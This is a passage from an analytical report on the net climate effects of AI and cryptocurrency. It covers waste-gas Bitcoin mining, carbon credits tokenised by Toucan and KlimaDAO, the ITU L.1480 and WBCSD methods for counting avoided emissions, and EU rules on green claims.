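These calculations assume that the operator would otherwise have kept flaring or venting the gas. A pipeline would usually be better for the climate than a mine. Customers can burn the piped gas in place of other gas, so it adds little to emissions apart from leaks. A mine whose engine burns 99% of the methane emits 3.0 tonnes of CO2e per tonne of methane. If the mine's payments lead an operator to delay a pipeline by a year, the emissions from that year cancel about a year and a half of the mine's savings over a flare that burns 92%.

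Batten cites an estimate that 30% of flaring takes place within five kilometres of a gas pipeline, and excludes those sites from the forecast. Pipeline capacity can be an obstacle as well as distance. In Utah, the oil company XCL Resources turned to Crusoe because it was short of capacity. A mobile mine suits a temporary shortage well, provided it leaves when the pipeline has room.

Operators could also use the gas on site, for example to replace diesel in drilling equipment, or pump it back underground. A ban on flaring would push them towards such options. In December 2023 the EPA adopted a rule that, as Crusoe describes it, would end routine flaring and require operators to find a beneficial use for the gas. Mining can be a way to comply, but the reduction in flaring would then be due to the rule. Mining should in that case be compared with the other ways the operator could have complied,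 and it might be worse.

### Whether mining keeps oil and gas flowing

Crusoe paid producers for their gas, and critics cited by Stoll and colleagues worry that such income prolongs the use of fossil fuels. Batten replies that Crusoe's profit of perhaps $27,200 a day was about 0.001% of the oil industry's. That comparison is irrelevant, because the income matters only at wells that are barely worth drilling or keeping open.

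The payment probably has little effect on most oil wells. In a hypothetical example, a well produces 150 barrels of oil a day, sold at $70 each, and 300,000 cubic feet of gas, for which the miner pays $1 per thousand cubic feet. The oil earns $10,500 a day and the gas adds $300, or about 3%. That much extra revenue would rarely determine whether the well keeps running.

A limit on flaring could matter much more. If an operator would otherwise have to pump less oil to stay within the limit, a generator lets production continue. Burning 300,000 cubic feet of gas a day in an engine that burns 99% of the methane, instead of a flare that burns 92%, saves about 11 tonnes of CO2e a day. If each barrel of oil emits 0.43 tonnes of CO2, and 20–60% of each extra barrel adds to world consumption, 40 to 130 extra barrels a day would cancel that saving. The well in the example produces more than that,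 so a mine that allowed it to stay open would probably add more emissions than it saved.

The argument is weakest for wells drilled to produce gas. NYDIG says its sister company, Stone Ridge Energy, controls a large amount of American gas production, and describes mining as a way to use stranded energy throughout the life of a gas well. Some of that gas might otherwise escape. But if an old well keeps producing only because a miner buys its gas, that gas would otherwise have stayed underground, and all the emissions from burning it are additional.

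### Does waste-gas mining replace other mining?

Crusoe estimated that generating its own electricity in 2023 avoided more than 230,000 tonnes of grid emissions, in addition to its methane savings. This assumes that the same computing would otherwise have used grid power, which is partly true for Bitcoin because the block reward is fixed.

In a simplified example, the network pays $100 a day, and a machine on grid power costs $10 a day, $5 for electricity and $5 for the machine. Ten machines can break even. If somebody adds an eleventh that runs on waste gas, each earns only $9.09. The owners of the other ten have already paid for their machines and still earn more than the $5 they spend on electricity, so they keep running them. When one of those machines wears out, its owner has no reason to replace it, and the network returns to ten machines. Waste-gas mining therefore adds to other mining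 at first and gradually replaces it.

Operators would immediately shut down old machines that cost more than $9.09 a day in electricity, so the real effect is between these cases. A rising bitcoin price can also hide this effect by allowing both kinds of miner to operate profitably.

Based on preliminary Cambridge estimates for December 2025, Bitcoin mining emits an average of about 0.25 tonnes of CO2e per MWh. Replacing a flare that destroys 92% of the methane with an engine that destroys 99% saves roughly 0.4 tonnes per MWh generated. If mining powered by the engine fully replaced average mining elsewhere, the saving would grow by more than half, but the extra saving would only reduce Bitcoin's own footprint.

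Even then, grid emissions fall only if nobody else takes the power. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Miners Unplug 23% as AI Revenue Surges 52%* (2026) estimates that the publicly listed miners it follows cut their computing power by 15% in the first half of 2026, while the whole network's fell by 10%. Much of the electricity went to AI. A gas-powered mine in North Dakota may push a Texan miner out of Bitcoin, but if that miner rents the site to an AI company, the power plants that supplied the miner keep running.

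## Carbon credits traded on blockchains

Some cryptocurrency projects aim to cut emissions by making carbon credits easier to buy, trace and trade. This helps the climate if it brings more money to projects that reduce emissions. But most of these ventures recorded existing credits on a blockchain, so the benefit depends on whether those credits represented real emissions reductions.

### How a credit is issued and used up

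A carbon credit starts with a project, such as a wind farm or a scheme to protect a forest. The developer picks a calculation method approved by a crediting programme. The largest programme belongs to Verra, an American non-profit. The number of credits is

credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

The baseline is the developer's estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. Leakage is emissions that the project pushes elsewhere, for example when loggers move to the next forest. An outside auditor checks the developer's claim, and the programme issues one numbered credit per tonne in its registry, a database of who owns each credit. Brokers may resell the credit several times. When a company uses it to offset its emissions, the registry marks it as *retired* and nobody should be able to sell it again.

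This market has several faults, and a public ledger could fix only some of them.

| Fault | What a shared ledger could do |
|---|---|
| An owner sells the same credit twice | Prevent it, as a single well-run registry already does |
| A developer registers one project in two registries | Reveal it, if both registries publish comparable records |
| The host country and a foreign buyer both count the same tonne | Record both claims, but governments still have to correct their accounts |
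| Buyers can't see what others pay | Publish the price of every trade made on the ledger |
| The reduction would have happened anyway | Nothing |
| The baseline is too high | Nothing |

The last two kinds of fault can increase emissions. In a hypothetical example, a company emits 100 tonnes and could cut 20 itself. It buys 100 credits instead, but only 16 represent real reductions. Emissions are then 4 tonnes higher than if the company had made the cuts, although it reports net emissions of zero.

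### Toucan's tokens and KlimaDAO's currency

The largest experiment began in October 2021, when the company Toucan opened a "bridge" from Verra's registry to a blockchain. *Zombies on the blockchain* (Badgley and Cullenward, 2022) explains that the owner of a credit retired it in Verra's registry and entered a cryptocurrency wallet's address as the beneficiary. Toucan's software then issued that wallet a token representing the same tonne.

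Each token still referred to a particular project, which made it awkward to trade. Toucan therefore created a pool. Anyone who deposited a token from a qualifying credit received a Base Carbon Tonne (BCT), and all BCTs were interchangeable. The main condition was that the emissions reduction behind the credit dated from 2008 or later. Because good and bad credits earned the same BCT, owners had an incentive to deposit the cheapest credits they could find.

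KlimaDAO, which launched the same month, provided most of the demand. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members make decisions by voting with tokens. KlimaDAO issued its own currency, KLIMA, in exchange for BCT and other assets, and kept at least one BCT in its treasury for each KLIMA. It also gave newly issued tokens to holders who locked up their KLIMA. Both organisations used Polygon, a proof-of-stake blockchain, so their own electricity use was small.

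KlimaDAO planned to "sweep the floor" of the carbon market by buying the cheapest credits and holding them, so that polluters would have to pay more for the rest. Higher prices would then encourage companies to cut their own emissions and developers to start better projects.

Demand was enormous for a few months. KLIMA briefly traded above $3,000, and Klima Protocol's *Roadmap & Timeline* puts its peak market value at $1.1 billion. The treasury eventually held more than 20 million credits, but even at $8 each, the top of BCT's early price range, 20 million credits would have been worth only $160 million. Most of KLIMA's value therefore depended on buyers hoping to sell it for more. The price fell to about $100 by mid-January 2022 and $20 by April. Long-term holders lost less than the fall in price suggests, because they had received extra tokens, but anyone who bought at $2,000 and didn't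 lock up their KLIMA had lost 99% by April.

Little of this money can have reached projects that cut emissions. At the mid-2021 price of $1–2 per renewable energy credit, the 21.6 million credits that had moved through the bridge by April 2022 would have sold for about $20–40 million. The true figure was probably higher because demand was rising, but much of the money would have gone to brokers and to developers whose projects were already running.

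### Old credits find a buyer

Badgley and Cullenward work for CarbonPlan, an American non-profit that checks the quality of climate programmes. They examined the credits that had been moved across the bridge and found that almost all were old. About 85% came from projects registered before 2013, so they were ineligible under the Paris Agreement's rules for reusing credits from an earlier UN programme. About 99.9% came from projects that began earning credits before 2016, so airlines could not use them in the international offsetting scheme for aviation. Most came from renewable energy projects. Energy Connects' *The Biggest Crypto Effort to End Useless Carbon Offsets Is Backfiring* reports that these projects would probably have gone ahead without the extra money.

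About 28% of the credits, or 6 million, came from what Badgley and Cullenward called "zombie" projects. A project counted as a zombie if nobody had retired any of its credits in the two years before Toucan's first retirement, or if more than 95% of its retirements were through Toucan. One was a hydropower plant in Yunnan, China, which had operated since 2006. Verra's registry showed no retirements from it until December 2021, after which Toucan's users retired more than 2 million credits in a few months.

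Payments made in 2021 could not have influenced the decision to build that plant. Its owners may have counted on selling credits when they built it, and buying old credits can in principle reassure developers that future credits will sell. But the plant had run for 15 years with hardly any demand for its credits, so it evidently didn't need the income to survive.

The zombie label measures demand, which is only an indirect sign of quality because buyers can ignore real credits and choose worthless ones. Still, the finding seriously undermines the plan to sweep the floor, which needed a limited supply of cheap credits to work. A trader could buy a credit for $1.50, turn it into a BCT worth $6 and make $4.50 before fees, so owners brought out credits that ordinary buyers had ignored for years. Toucan's team acknowledged on its governance forum that the approach needed "a finite supply" of low-quality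 credits.

Traders also made tokens from credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as waste when factories make a refrigerant. Europe had banned such credits from its carbon market because some factories seemed to produce extra gas so they could be paid for destroying it. *A response to KlimaDAO's analysis of Base Carbon Tonne tokens* (Cullenward, 2022) reports that traders turned more than 600,000 of these credits into tokens before Toucan blocked the practice.

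### Verra's ban and the founders' defence

In November 2021, Verra's *Statement on Crypto* warned that people traded tokens linked to carbon credits at their own risk. On 25 May 2022, Verra (2022) banned the creation of tokens from retired credits. Retirement normally means that somebody has used up a credit's environmental benefit, so if a token based on that credit circulates afterwards, someone else could claim the same benefit again.

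Toucan's *Response to Verra's May 25th Announcement* explains that Toucan required owners to retire their credits before turning them into tokens so that they couldn't sell the same credit both on and off the blockchain. This was probably the safest method available without Verra's cooperation, but it meant that holders couldn't return their tokens to Verra's registry when prices on the blockchain fell.

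Verra proposed to "immobilise" credits instead. According to Global ELR's *Verra Announces Public Consultation on Proposed Approach to Third Party Crypto Instruments* (2022), Verra would freeze a credit in its registry while a token represented it. The owner could later destroy the token and either retire the credit or make it tradable again. S&P Global (2022) reported that Toucan welcomed the proposal, while KlimaDAO criticised Verra's "closed door" approach.

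Toucan replied to CarbonPlan that the weak credits came from the established carbon market, which is fair, because Verra had approved every credit in the pool. It conceded that the additionality of many of these credits was relatively poor, though it disputed the definition of a zombie project. Toucan also argued that openness had made the criticism possible, but this is only partly right. Badgley and Cullenward could identify the credits because Verra's ordinary database listed the retirements and their beneficiaries. They agreed, however, that a public blockchain makes later trades much easier to follow than a conventional registry does.

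KlimaDAO argued in September 2022 that large companies bought credits from the same projects, and named Delta Air Lines as the biggest user. Cullenward replied that popularity is not evidence of quality. He also quoted David Antonioli, then Verra's chief executive, as saying that Verra had accepted the old renewable energy projects before it "came to the conclusion that they were no longer additional".

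Both organisations later changed their practices. Toucan added a pool for nature-based credits in January 2022 and proposed tighter age limits for BCT. Ledger Insights reported that KlimaDAO spent more than $1 million retiring its lowest-quality credits. KlimaDAO's successor, Klima Protocol, admits in *From Experiment to Infrastructure* (2025) that early trading methods made credit prices volatile and that the first version launched without a way to retire credits. Klima Protocol now works only with registries that agree to have their credits put on a blockchain.

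### How many credits represent real reductions

These reforms matter more because the best evidence shows that Verra and other programmes often failed to check credits reliably beforehand. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. It included only studies that compared projects with a credible alternative, such as similar land outside the project or data from before it began. It estimated that 812 million of 972 million credits did not represent real reductions.

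| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% |
| Avoiding deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying sulphur hexafluoride, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction |
| Improved forest management in the United States | No significant reduction |

The wind result is the most relevant to BCT, since most of its credits came from renewable energy. Wind farms are expensive to build and earn most of their income from electricity. Credits add a small and unpredictable amount, so a bank will rarely decide to lend because of them. Researchers found that some wind farms in India built without credits looked less profitable than others that received them.

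HFC-23 credits did best in this assessment, although CarbonPlan treats them as the worst kind. Factories had no commercial reason to destroy the gas, so its destruction was usually additional, even if some factories made more gas than they needed to. However, the 68% figure comes from a handful of plants and may not apply to the credits that traders brought to Toucan.

Probst and colleagues cover about a fifth of all credits issued, so the rest could be better or worse. They also counted projects without a statistically significant effect as having achieved nothing, which may slightly understate what those projects achieved. Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025) reviewed the wider literature in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* and reached a similar conclusion. They found that the most widely used programmes often overestimate their effect by a factor of five to ten or more.

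A blockchain can't correct such errors, because it proves only who holds a certificate. Cullenward quotes the White House science office, which concluded in 2022 that the trust problem in carbon markets was "not the trust issue that blockchain or distributed ledgers solve". Buyers worry that the tonne of emissions a credit represents was never avoided, but seldom that the seller will fail to deliver the credit.

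### Whether satellites and sensors would help

Supporters of blockchain credits respond to this objection by proposing to record satellite images or sensor readings on the ledger automatically, so that nobody has to trust a developer's report. This would make measurements harder to falsify, but most of the overestimate has other causes.

Suppose a hypothetical forest project's baseline predicts the loss of 1,000 hectares a year. Satellites show a loss of 200 hectares, so the developer earns credits for saving 800. But similar forests without a project lose only 300 hectares, so the real saving is 100, and the developer has received eight times as many credits as it should have. Even a perfect record of the forest would correct little of this error, because most of it comes from the baseline. If the satellites had missed 20 hectares of loss, for example, correcting the record would reduce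 the claim only from 800 hectares to 780.

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 forest projects from Verra's registry. Each evaluation compared the projects with similar unprotected forests over the same years. Most projects slowed deforestation, but together they claimed 10.7 times more avoided deforestation than the comparisons supported. A few very large projects account for much of this excess, but even without the nine biggest, the projects claimed about four times too much.

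Some people in the industry had argued that the global satellite maps used by researchers miss deforestation that developers' own maps detect. Swinfield and colleagues found no sign of this. A European Union map showed a median forest loss of 0.26% a year inside the projects, higher than the 0.17% the developers reported.

In the 17 projects with enough data for a closer look, differences in measuring forest loss inside the project explained about 2% of the excess. The main causes were how developers chose the areas used to set the baseline and how they predicted future deforestation. The areas they chose were easier to reach and already less forested than the projects. How much each cause contributed is very uncertain. The result also casts doubt on whether Toucan's nature-based pool fixes the faults of BCT, although the study did not examine that pool's credits separately.

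Satellites can still help a great deal if analysts use them to build a better counterfactual. Swinfield and colleagues recommend issuing credits only after comparing a project with similar forests observed over the same period. This requires images of land outside the project and a fair way to choose that land. The comparison would be equally good whether it was stored on a blockchain or in an ordinary database.

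Sensors help more when the main doubt is whether people use a device. In a randomised trial in India, 40% of households that received an efficient cookstove kept using their old one too, and wood use did not fall significantly. Meters on stoves can detect low use, which surveys often miss because people tend to give the answers they think the developer wants. Probst and colleagues report that the one cookstove method based on direct metering has the lowest risk of issuing too many credits. But a meter can't show whether the family would have bought the stove anyway.

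### A shared record for the registries

The Climate Action Data Trust (CAD Trust) may be both the most useful successor and the least ambitious. It was founded by the World Bank, Singapore's government and the International Emissions Trading Association, an industry group, and it doesn't sell tokens. The World Bank's *Climate Action Data (CAD) Trust* describes a blockchain-based system that collects data from many registries in a common format, so that anyone can look for projects listed twice.

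Verra and the UN's older crediting programme joined CAD Trust, according to Ledger Insights' *World Bank-backed meta carbon registry CAD Trust launches with Verra, CDM, others*. The Straits Times' *Singapore-backed platform CAD Trust boosts transparency, covers 85% of carbon credit market* reports that the platform's public dashboard has had 730,000 visits since December 2023, and that the platform still needs more national registries and lasting funding.

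National registries matter because countries can now buy credits from one another to meet their targets under the Paris Agreement. If Ghana sells Switzerland a credit for one tonne, Ghana has to add that tonne to its own reported emissions. A shared record makes it easier to notice when a country fails to do this. Preventing such double counting could reduce emissions indirectly if the country then has to make a real cut to meet its target. CAD Trust's published aims concern transparency and double counting, and neither its visitor numbers nor its market coverage shows that it has led to such cuts.

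In 2025 J.P. Morgan announced tests of a system for issuing credits as tokens directly from a registry, without retiring them first. EcoRegistry and the International Carbon Registry completed tests, and S&P Global planned to start its own. The tests were meant to check whether the systems could connect, whether their data matched and whether the functions worked. The bank calls tokenisation "not a fix-all solution" and says that the market also needs better monitoring of projects.

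KlimaDAO's successor, Klima Protocol, relaunched in February 2026. Blockworks' *Token Transparency Klima Protocol* (2026) contains the project's July filing on the new design. Suppliers deliver approved credits in exchange for a token, and buyers spend the token to retire credits. Nobody can withdraw a credit to resell it, which removes one cause of the earlier confusion. Prices are public and follow a formula that token holders can influence. According to the filing, nobody has yet tested this arrangement at scale, and the capital behind the project is just over $3 million.

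Klima's website describes the new system as "fully decentralised", but the filing shows that a Swiss foundation and a Dubai company jointly control changes to the software, and that the team has so far decided which credits to accept. Central control may be an advantage, since somebody has to exclude bad credits. But buyers must then trust the judgement of a small organisation, much as they had to trust Verra's.

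By mid-2024, Klima and its marketplace had handled the retirement of more than a million tonnes of credits. This is a count of credits used, and the actual reduction in emissions could be anywhere from very little to close to a million tonnes. Klima has also put almost $3 million into projects through agreements to buy future credits. These payments are more likely than purchases of old credits to fund reductions that would not otherwise have happened, because they arrive while a developer is still deciding what to build. Testing whether they did so would require comparing those projects with similar ones that did not get the money.

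### Hourly certificates and power trading between neighbours

Some blockchain companies issue certificates for clean electricity instead of carbon credits. An ordinary certificate represents one megawatt-hour of renewable power generated at some point in a year. The data centre in the earlier solar example could therefore claim to be 100% renewable, although it used 60% of its electricity when the sun was down. With hourly certificates, the solar farm could cover at most 40% of the data centre's use. To cover the rest, the data centre would have to pay for wind, batteries or another source that works at night.

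Hourly certificates could reduce emissions. In simulations by energy researchers at Princeton University, matching electricity consumption with new clean power hour by hour cut emissions from the grid, while annual matching did little. The benefit comes from the stricter matching rule and from requiring new plants, because an old hydropower dam can sell hourly certificates without adding any clean power. A blockchain can stop an owner from selling the same certificate twice, but so can an ordinary registry. The American registry M-RETS has issued hourly certificates without a cryptocurrency.

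In *peer-to-peer trading*, households with solar panels sell spare electricity directly to their neighbours. Smart meters record how much each home produces and uses, and software matches buyers with sellers. A project in Brooklyn demonstrated the idea in 2016, and 37 households in the Swiss town of Walenstadt took part in a larger trial in 2019. The trials showed that such a market can work, but not that it cuts emissions.

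The electricity takes the same path whoever pays for it. If a household exports two kilowatt-hours at noon, its neighbours' appliances will probably use them even if the utility is the official buyer. Trading between neighbours changes emissions only if it changes what people do, such as running the washing machine at noon or installing more panels. If the utility pays 8 cents for a kilowatt-hour and a neighbour pays 15, the extra 7 cents may persuade some people to buy panels, but the utility could provide the same incentive by raising its price at the hours when solar power is most useful. To isolate the effect of trading, a trial would have to offer some streets the trading system and similar streets the same prices without it, then compare how many panels people install and when they use power.

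## What the cases share, and how to count the net effect

The claims for AI and cryptocurrency rest on very different kinds of evidence. For each case, the table lists the evidence, the alternative used for comparison, the size of the effect if known, and the main things missing from the count.

| Case | Evidence and who produced it | Compared with | Size (tonnes of CO2 or CO2e) | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
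| Global forecasts of cleaner energy, food and transport | Models by Stern and colleagues and the IEA | The same year without extra AI | 1.4–5.4 billion in 2035 | Rebound, enabled emissions |
| AI control of cooling plants | Energy readings by Google and Trane | Standard controls on alternate days | 9–13% of the plant's energy | Rebound, hot months |
| Solar maps | Google's estimate from installed panels | No panels | 6 million over the panels' lifetimes | Additionality |
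| Contrail avoidance | Satellite images of 2,404 flights, analysed by Google and partners | Randomly chosen control flights | 11.6% fewer contrails | Contrails over the eastern Atlantic |
| Methane alerts | UNEP's satellite estimates of leak rates | Leaks continuing for a year | Up to 12 million a year | Leaks that would have stopped anyway |
| AI in oil production | ExxonMobil's forecast of extra output | Not stated | 1.6–4.7 million a year added | Other companies' extra oil |
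| New materials | Crystals predicted by DeepMind and others | None | Unknown | Every term |
| Bitcoin mines in Texas | A grid model by Bruno and colleagues | The same grid without mines | 2–29 million a year added | Batteries, cheaper wind farms later |
| Clean-power contracts for AI | Contracts announced by the buyers | Often no new plant | Unknown | Additionality, delayed coal closures |
| Mining with waste gas | Crusoe's records of gas burned | An average flare | About 0.2 million in 2023 | Each flare's efficiency, extra oil |
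| Carbon credits on blockchains | CarbonPlan's analysis of the credits | Developers' own baselines | Unknown | Additionality |

The largest reduction here backed by measurements is the 12 million tonnes a year from repaired methane leaks, which is less than a hundredth of the smallest global forecast. The forecasts could still be right, because controlled comparisons are easiest to run at one cooling plant or one airline, and thousands of small savings could add up to a large one. But anyone who scales up a trial's results assumes that later sites will be as well equipped as the early ones.

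Low uptake has limited the results more often than poor technique has. Flights that followed Google's avoidance plan made roughly half as many contrails, but only 9% of eligible flights followed it. Satellites found thousands of methane plumes, but only 13% of the alerts got a response, and better detection would have done little to raise that share.

Public policy can decide whether a technology cuts emissions or adds to them. A flexible data centre lets a grid manage without new gas turbines, but emissions still rise if the old coal plants run for longer. A generator at an oil well is better than a flare but worse than the pipeline that a flaring ban might have led to.

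The usual gaps in estimates of the net effect are what would have happened without the technology and how it changes other people's behaviour. A seller can't measure either with its own meters, and has little commercial reason to look for them. The computers' own footprint is seldom what is missing. It is usually too small to matter for narrow machine learning, but accounts for nearly the whole net effect of Bitcoin mining on an ordinary grid.

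### Assessing a claim under ITU-T L.1480

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has a method for filling these gaps. Its Recommendation L.1480 explains how to assess the effect of digital technology on emissions in other sectors. It was first published in December 2022, and ITU's *Enabling the Net Zero transition* (2025) lists a July 2025 revision as the version in force. According to ITU's summary (2025), the revision covers anything from one customer's use of a product to its use worldwide, and includes rebound.

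Bergmark (2023), in *An introduction to Recommendation ITU-T L.1480*, defines the terms used in the first edition. *First order effects* come from the physical existence of the technology, so they correspond to its footprint. *Second order effects* come from using the technology, and can be avoided or added emissions. *Higher order effects* come from changes in consumption, lifestyles and values, and include rebound. Orange's *Recommendation L.1480 quantifies all usage related CO2 impacts including the rebound effect* uses remote working as an example, where less commuting is a second order effect and moving to a second home to work is a higher order one. The net result is the sum of all three, with savings and increases given opposite signs.

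An assessment has six steps. Suppose an organiser wants to know whether moving a conference online reduced emissions.

1. Define the goal. The organiser decides whether to assess this conference or online conferences in general.
2. Set the scope. This covers the period, the types of effect and the depth of the analysis. The assessment can take place before, during or after the event.
3. Model the effects, collect data and calculate. The organiser draws a *consequence tree*, a diagram that starts with the decision and branches into everything it changes. One branch might be cancelled flights, another the servers that carry the video. A third might be the people who joined only because it was online.
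4. Interpret the results, including how much they depend on uncertain assumptions.
5. Report them.
6. Have somebody review the work critically.

In the method's first edition, a Tier 1 assessment has to estimate higher order effects, while a Tier 2 assessment only has to identify them. Tier 3 is a rough screening with less specific data. A company that chooses Tier 2 or 3 can therefore follow the method and still publish a figure that leaves out rebound.

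The worked examples published so far suggest that this will be common. *GHG impact assessment of vertical/cross-domains use cases* (2025), by AIOTI, a European industry association for connected devices, applies the revised method to four projects. At least three of the four assessments use Tier 3. One assessment, of automated inspection in factories, includes emissions from workers' physical effort, travel and waste. A company should be careful about counting such emissions as savings when a machine takes over the work, because most of the workers would still eat and travel in their next job.

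### The business council's gates

The World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), an association of large companies, publishes the other main method. Its *Guidance on Avoided Emissions* (2025) updates the first version, from 2023. *A new perspective for businesses to scale climate innovations*, also from WBCSD, describes two years of testing by members and a 60-day public consultation. The members know how products work in practice, but many also have an interest in advertising the emissions their products avoid.

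Before a company calculates anything, it has to pass three "gates":

- *The company's own record.* It must publish an inventory of its emissions and set targets in line with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Large companies need an outside check of the inventory.
- *The type of product.* A recognised source, such as the UN's climate science body, must list it as a way to cut emissions. Products for extracting, producing or selling fossil fuels are ineligible.
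- *The product's contribution.* The reduction must be significant, and the company has to show that the product caused it.

The test of the company's record is weaker than it sounds, because WBCSD requires companies to set a target but only recommends that they report their progress towards it. A technology company whose emissions have risen for five years could still pass.

The calculation has five steps. The company chooses a period, defines a reference scenario, estimates life-cycle emissions with and without the product, subtracts one from the other, and then checks again that the contribution is significant. The reference scenario, or counterfactual, should be the most likely alternative to the product. If a customer's boiler has worn out, the alternative to a heat pump is the average new heating system on the market, because the customer needed a new system anyway. Comparing the heat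 pump with the old boiler would overstate the emissions saved.

WBCSD illustrates this with invented numbers. In its first year, a heat pump emits 3.0 kg of CO2e and a gas boiler 3.5 kg. Of the buyers, 90% would otherwise have chosen a boiler and 10% a heat pump, so the reference is

0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 3.45 kg

and the saving is 0.45 kg. But the published answer is 0.95 kg, because the guidance subtracts 2.5 kg for the heat pump instead of 3.0. The mistake more than doubles the saving. It also makes ten years of such savings look larger than the forecast for the same heat pump, and WBCSD attributes that difference to better data.

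This mistake can happen in a worked example with three numbers, so it can also happen in a company's sustainability report. An outside reviewer would probably catch it, but the guidance only requires a company to say whether anyone has reviewed its claim.

When several products contribute to one reduction, dividing the credit is optional under the guidance. A company that divides it should use the exact contribution if it can measure it. Otherwise, it can divide the credit in proportion to cost, according to another relationship, or equally. These fallback rules assign credit but don't establish additionality, so the shares for a solar roof can add up correctly even if the family would have bought the panels anyway.

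### Which claims would pass

The cooling trials by Google and Trane come closest to passing. They compared AI with a well-tuned version of the controls a building would otherwise have used, and WBCSD lists building management systems as an eligible product type. A full claim would also have to include the emissions from sensors and servers, and an estimate of whether people use more cooling when it costs less.

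Google's claim of 6 million tonnes for its solar maps would probably fail the requirement on the product's contribution. Software for planning solar installations is eligible in principle, but it has to be an essential component that nobody could replace without losing a significant part of the reduction. Installers can often manage without the maps, so only a claim limited to the extra roofs that got solar panels because of them might pass.

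Fuel-efficient routing is harder to classify. WBCSD lists transport routing among its eligible digital products, but it excludes "nudges" and efficiency products for cars with combustion engines, and a suggested route for a petrol car seems to be both.

The contrail trial had the best counterfactual of all the cases, but on a strict reading neither method covers it, because both deal with greenhouse gas emissions and contrails are clouds. Airlines that want to report avoided contrails will need separate rules.

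The business council's guidance also excludes methane detection for oil companies, Crusoe's generators at oil wells and any software that optimises drilling, because they all serve fossil fuel production. Companies therefore can't advertise these savings, which seems too strict for a tool that stops a leak. The exclusion is also too lenient, because it doesn't make a software company report the extra oil its customers produce. L.1480 is better here because, as Bergmark explains, it covers added as well as avoided emissions, so an assessor could apply it to drilling software. Crusoe's figures could also pass under L.1480 if there were measurements of the flares its generators replaced.

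In the model by Bruno and colleagues, Bitcoin mining on the Texas grid raises net emissions, even if the miners are very flexible.

The business council's guidance covers only products that companies have already sold, so it doesn't apply to the global forecasts. L.1480 does allow worldwide assessments made in advance. Stern and colleagues state their reference scenario and discuss rebound without estimating it, so their forecast might satisfy Tier 2 but not Tier 1. BCG's 5–10% figure would not satisfy any tier, because BCG never said what its clients would have done without AI.

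### The law on environmental claims

Both methods are voluntary, but misleading environmental claims can break consumer law. In the European Union, Directive 2024/825 has applied since 27 September 2026. Under it, companies may not tell consumers in general terms that a product is "green" or "climate friendly" unless they can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. They may not present the benefit of one activity as a benefit of the whole business. The directive also bans claims, based on offsetting, that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on emissions.

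A company that sold a chatbot or a cryptocurrency as "carbon neutral" because it had retired carbon credits would therefore break the rules, whether a blockchain or an ordinary registry recorded the credits. Advertising a chatbot with the slogan "our AI helps the climate" would also be risky if the evidence came from a solar map. But the directive covers marketing to consumers, so it probably doesn't apply to statements to policymakers, where Google used the 5–10% figure.

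The European Commission had proposed a stricter law, the Green Claims Directive, which would have required companies to get an outside check before making a specific environmental claim. Negotiations broke down in June 2025. Joshi uses the proposal's definition of greenwashing, which covers claims that are unclear or poorly substantiated, and argues that vague use of the word "AI" fits this definition.

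In April 2025, Britain's competition authority gained the power to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, including about the environment. The US Federal Trade Commission's Green Guides, which date from 2012, give advice on offsets and general environmental claims but have no section on emissions that a product helps its users avoid.

### Whether useful AI can excuse the rest

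WBCSD forbids companies to subtract avoided emissions from their own inventories. If software cuts a supermarket's emissions by 100 tonnes, the supermarket already reports the reduction. If the software company also takes 100 tonnes off its own total, the two inventories together show a cut of 200 tonnes. The net-effect formula also subtracts a footprint from a saving, but it compares the world's emissions with and without the software, so it counts each tonne once. Google's statement that the reductions it enabled were about three times its own emissions doesn't formally subtract one from the other, but it encourages readers to do so.

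David Rolnick, a computer scientist who co-founded the non-profit Climate Change AI, complained in a post quoted by Joshi about the sales pitch that AI uses a lot of energy but also helps the climate. He wrote that the kinds of AI useful for the climate are mostly not the kinds that consume so much electricity, and that "we can have the former without the latter". Joshi makes the same argument and compares the pitch to a private jet maker calling its product "transport" and taking credit for bicycles.

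Suppose narrow machine learning avoids 100 tonnes of emissions and emits 1, while generative AI avoids 5 and emits 30. AI as a whole then avoids a net 74 tonnes, so it is accurate to say that AI reduces emissions. But without generative AI, the net reduction would be 99 tonnes. The combined benefit is a reason to use generative AI only if at least 25 of the 100 tonnes avoided by narrow machine learning depend on it.

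The sizes of the two footprints are uncertain. Joshi cites scenarios from the equipment maker Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much energy as traditional AI in 2030. But in *AI That Helps the Climate Is Very Different*, an interview with Jungblut (2026), Joshi said that the research had found no reliable figures for traditional AI's energy use, and that "we assume that it is not massive". Google's solar maps and contrail forecasts fit that assumption, since they take very little computing.

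One reply to Rolnick is that the two kinds of AI share hardware. Demand for chatbots has paid for faster and more efficient chips, which wind forecasters can also use. But the same demand makes chips scarce. The IEA reports a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Small users may well be paying more because of the boom.

A better reply is that different kinds of AI share research. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, came from work on machine translation, and DeepMind's protein model, AlphaFold, uses a version of its central idea. Advances in language AI could help climate research again. But scientists can keep using a published idea whether or not anyone builds more data centres, so past discoveries don't justify future electricity use.

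The strongest challenge to Rolnick comes from general models that now do scientific and engineering work themselves. AlphaEvolve, for example, improved Google's scheduling. A general coding agent can also write the software for a narrow climate model. Joshi's audit found almost no such benefits, but it covered documents from 2023 to 2025, and general models have since become much more capable.

The electricity for such a project can be small. Rottenberg and colleagues cite estimates of about 0.3 watt-hours for an ordinary ChatGPT query, and tasks done by agents can take a thousand times more. If an engineering firm ran 10,000 such tasks to design a better building controller, they would use

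10,000 × 1,000 × 0.3 Wh = 3 MWh

At 0.4 tonnes per MWh, generating that electricity emits 1.2 tonnes of CO2. The controller in the opening example saved a net 15 tonnes a year, so one installation would offset the emissions from the design in about a month.

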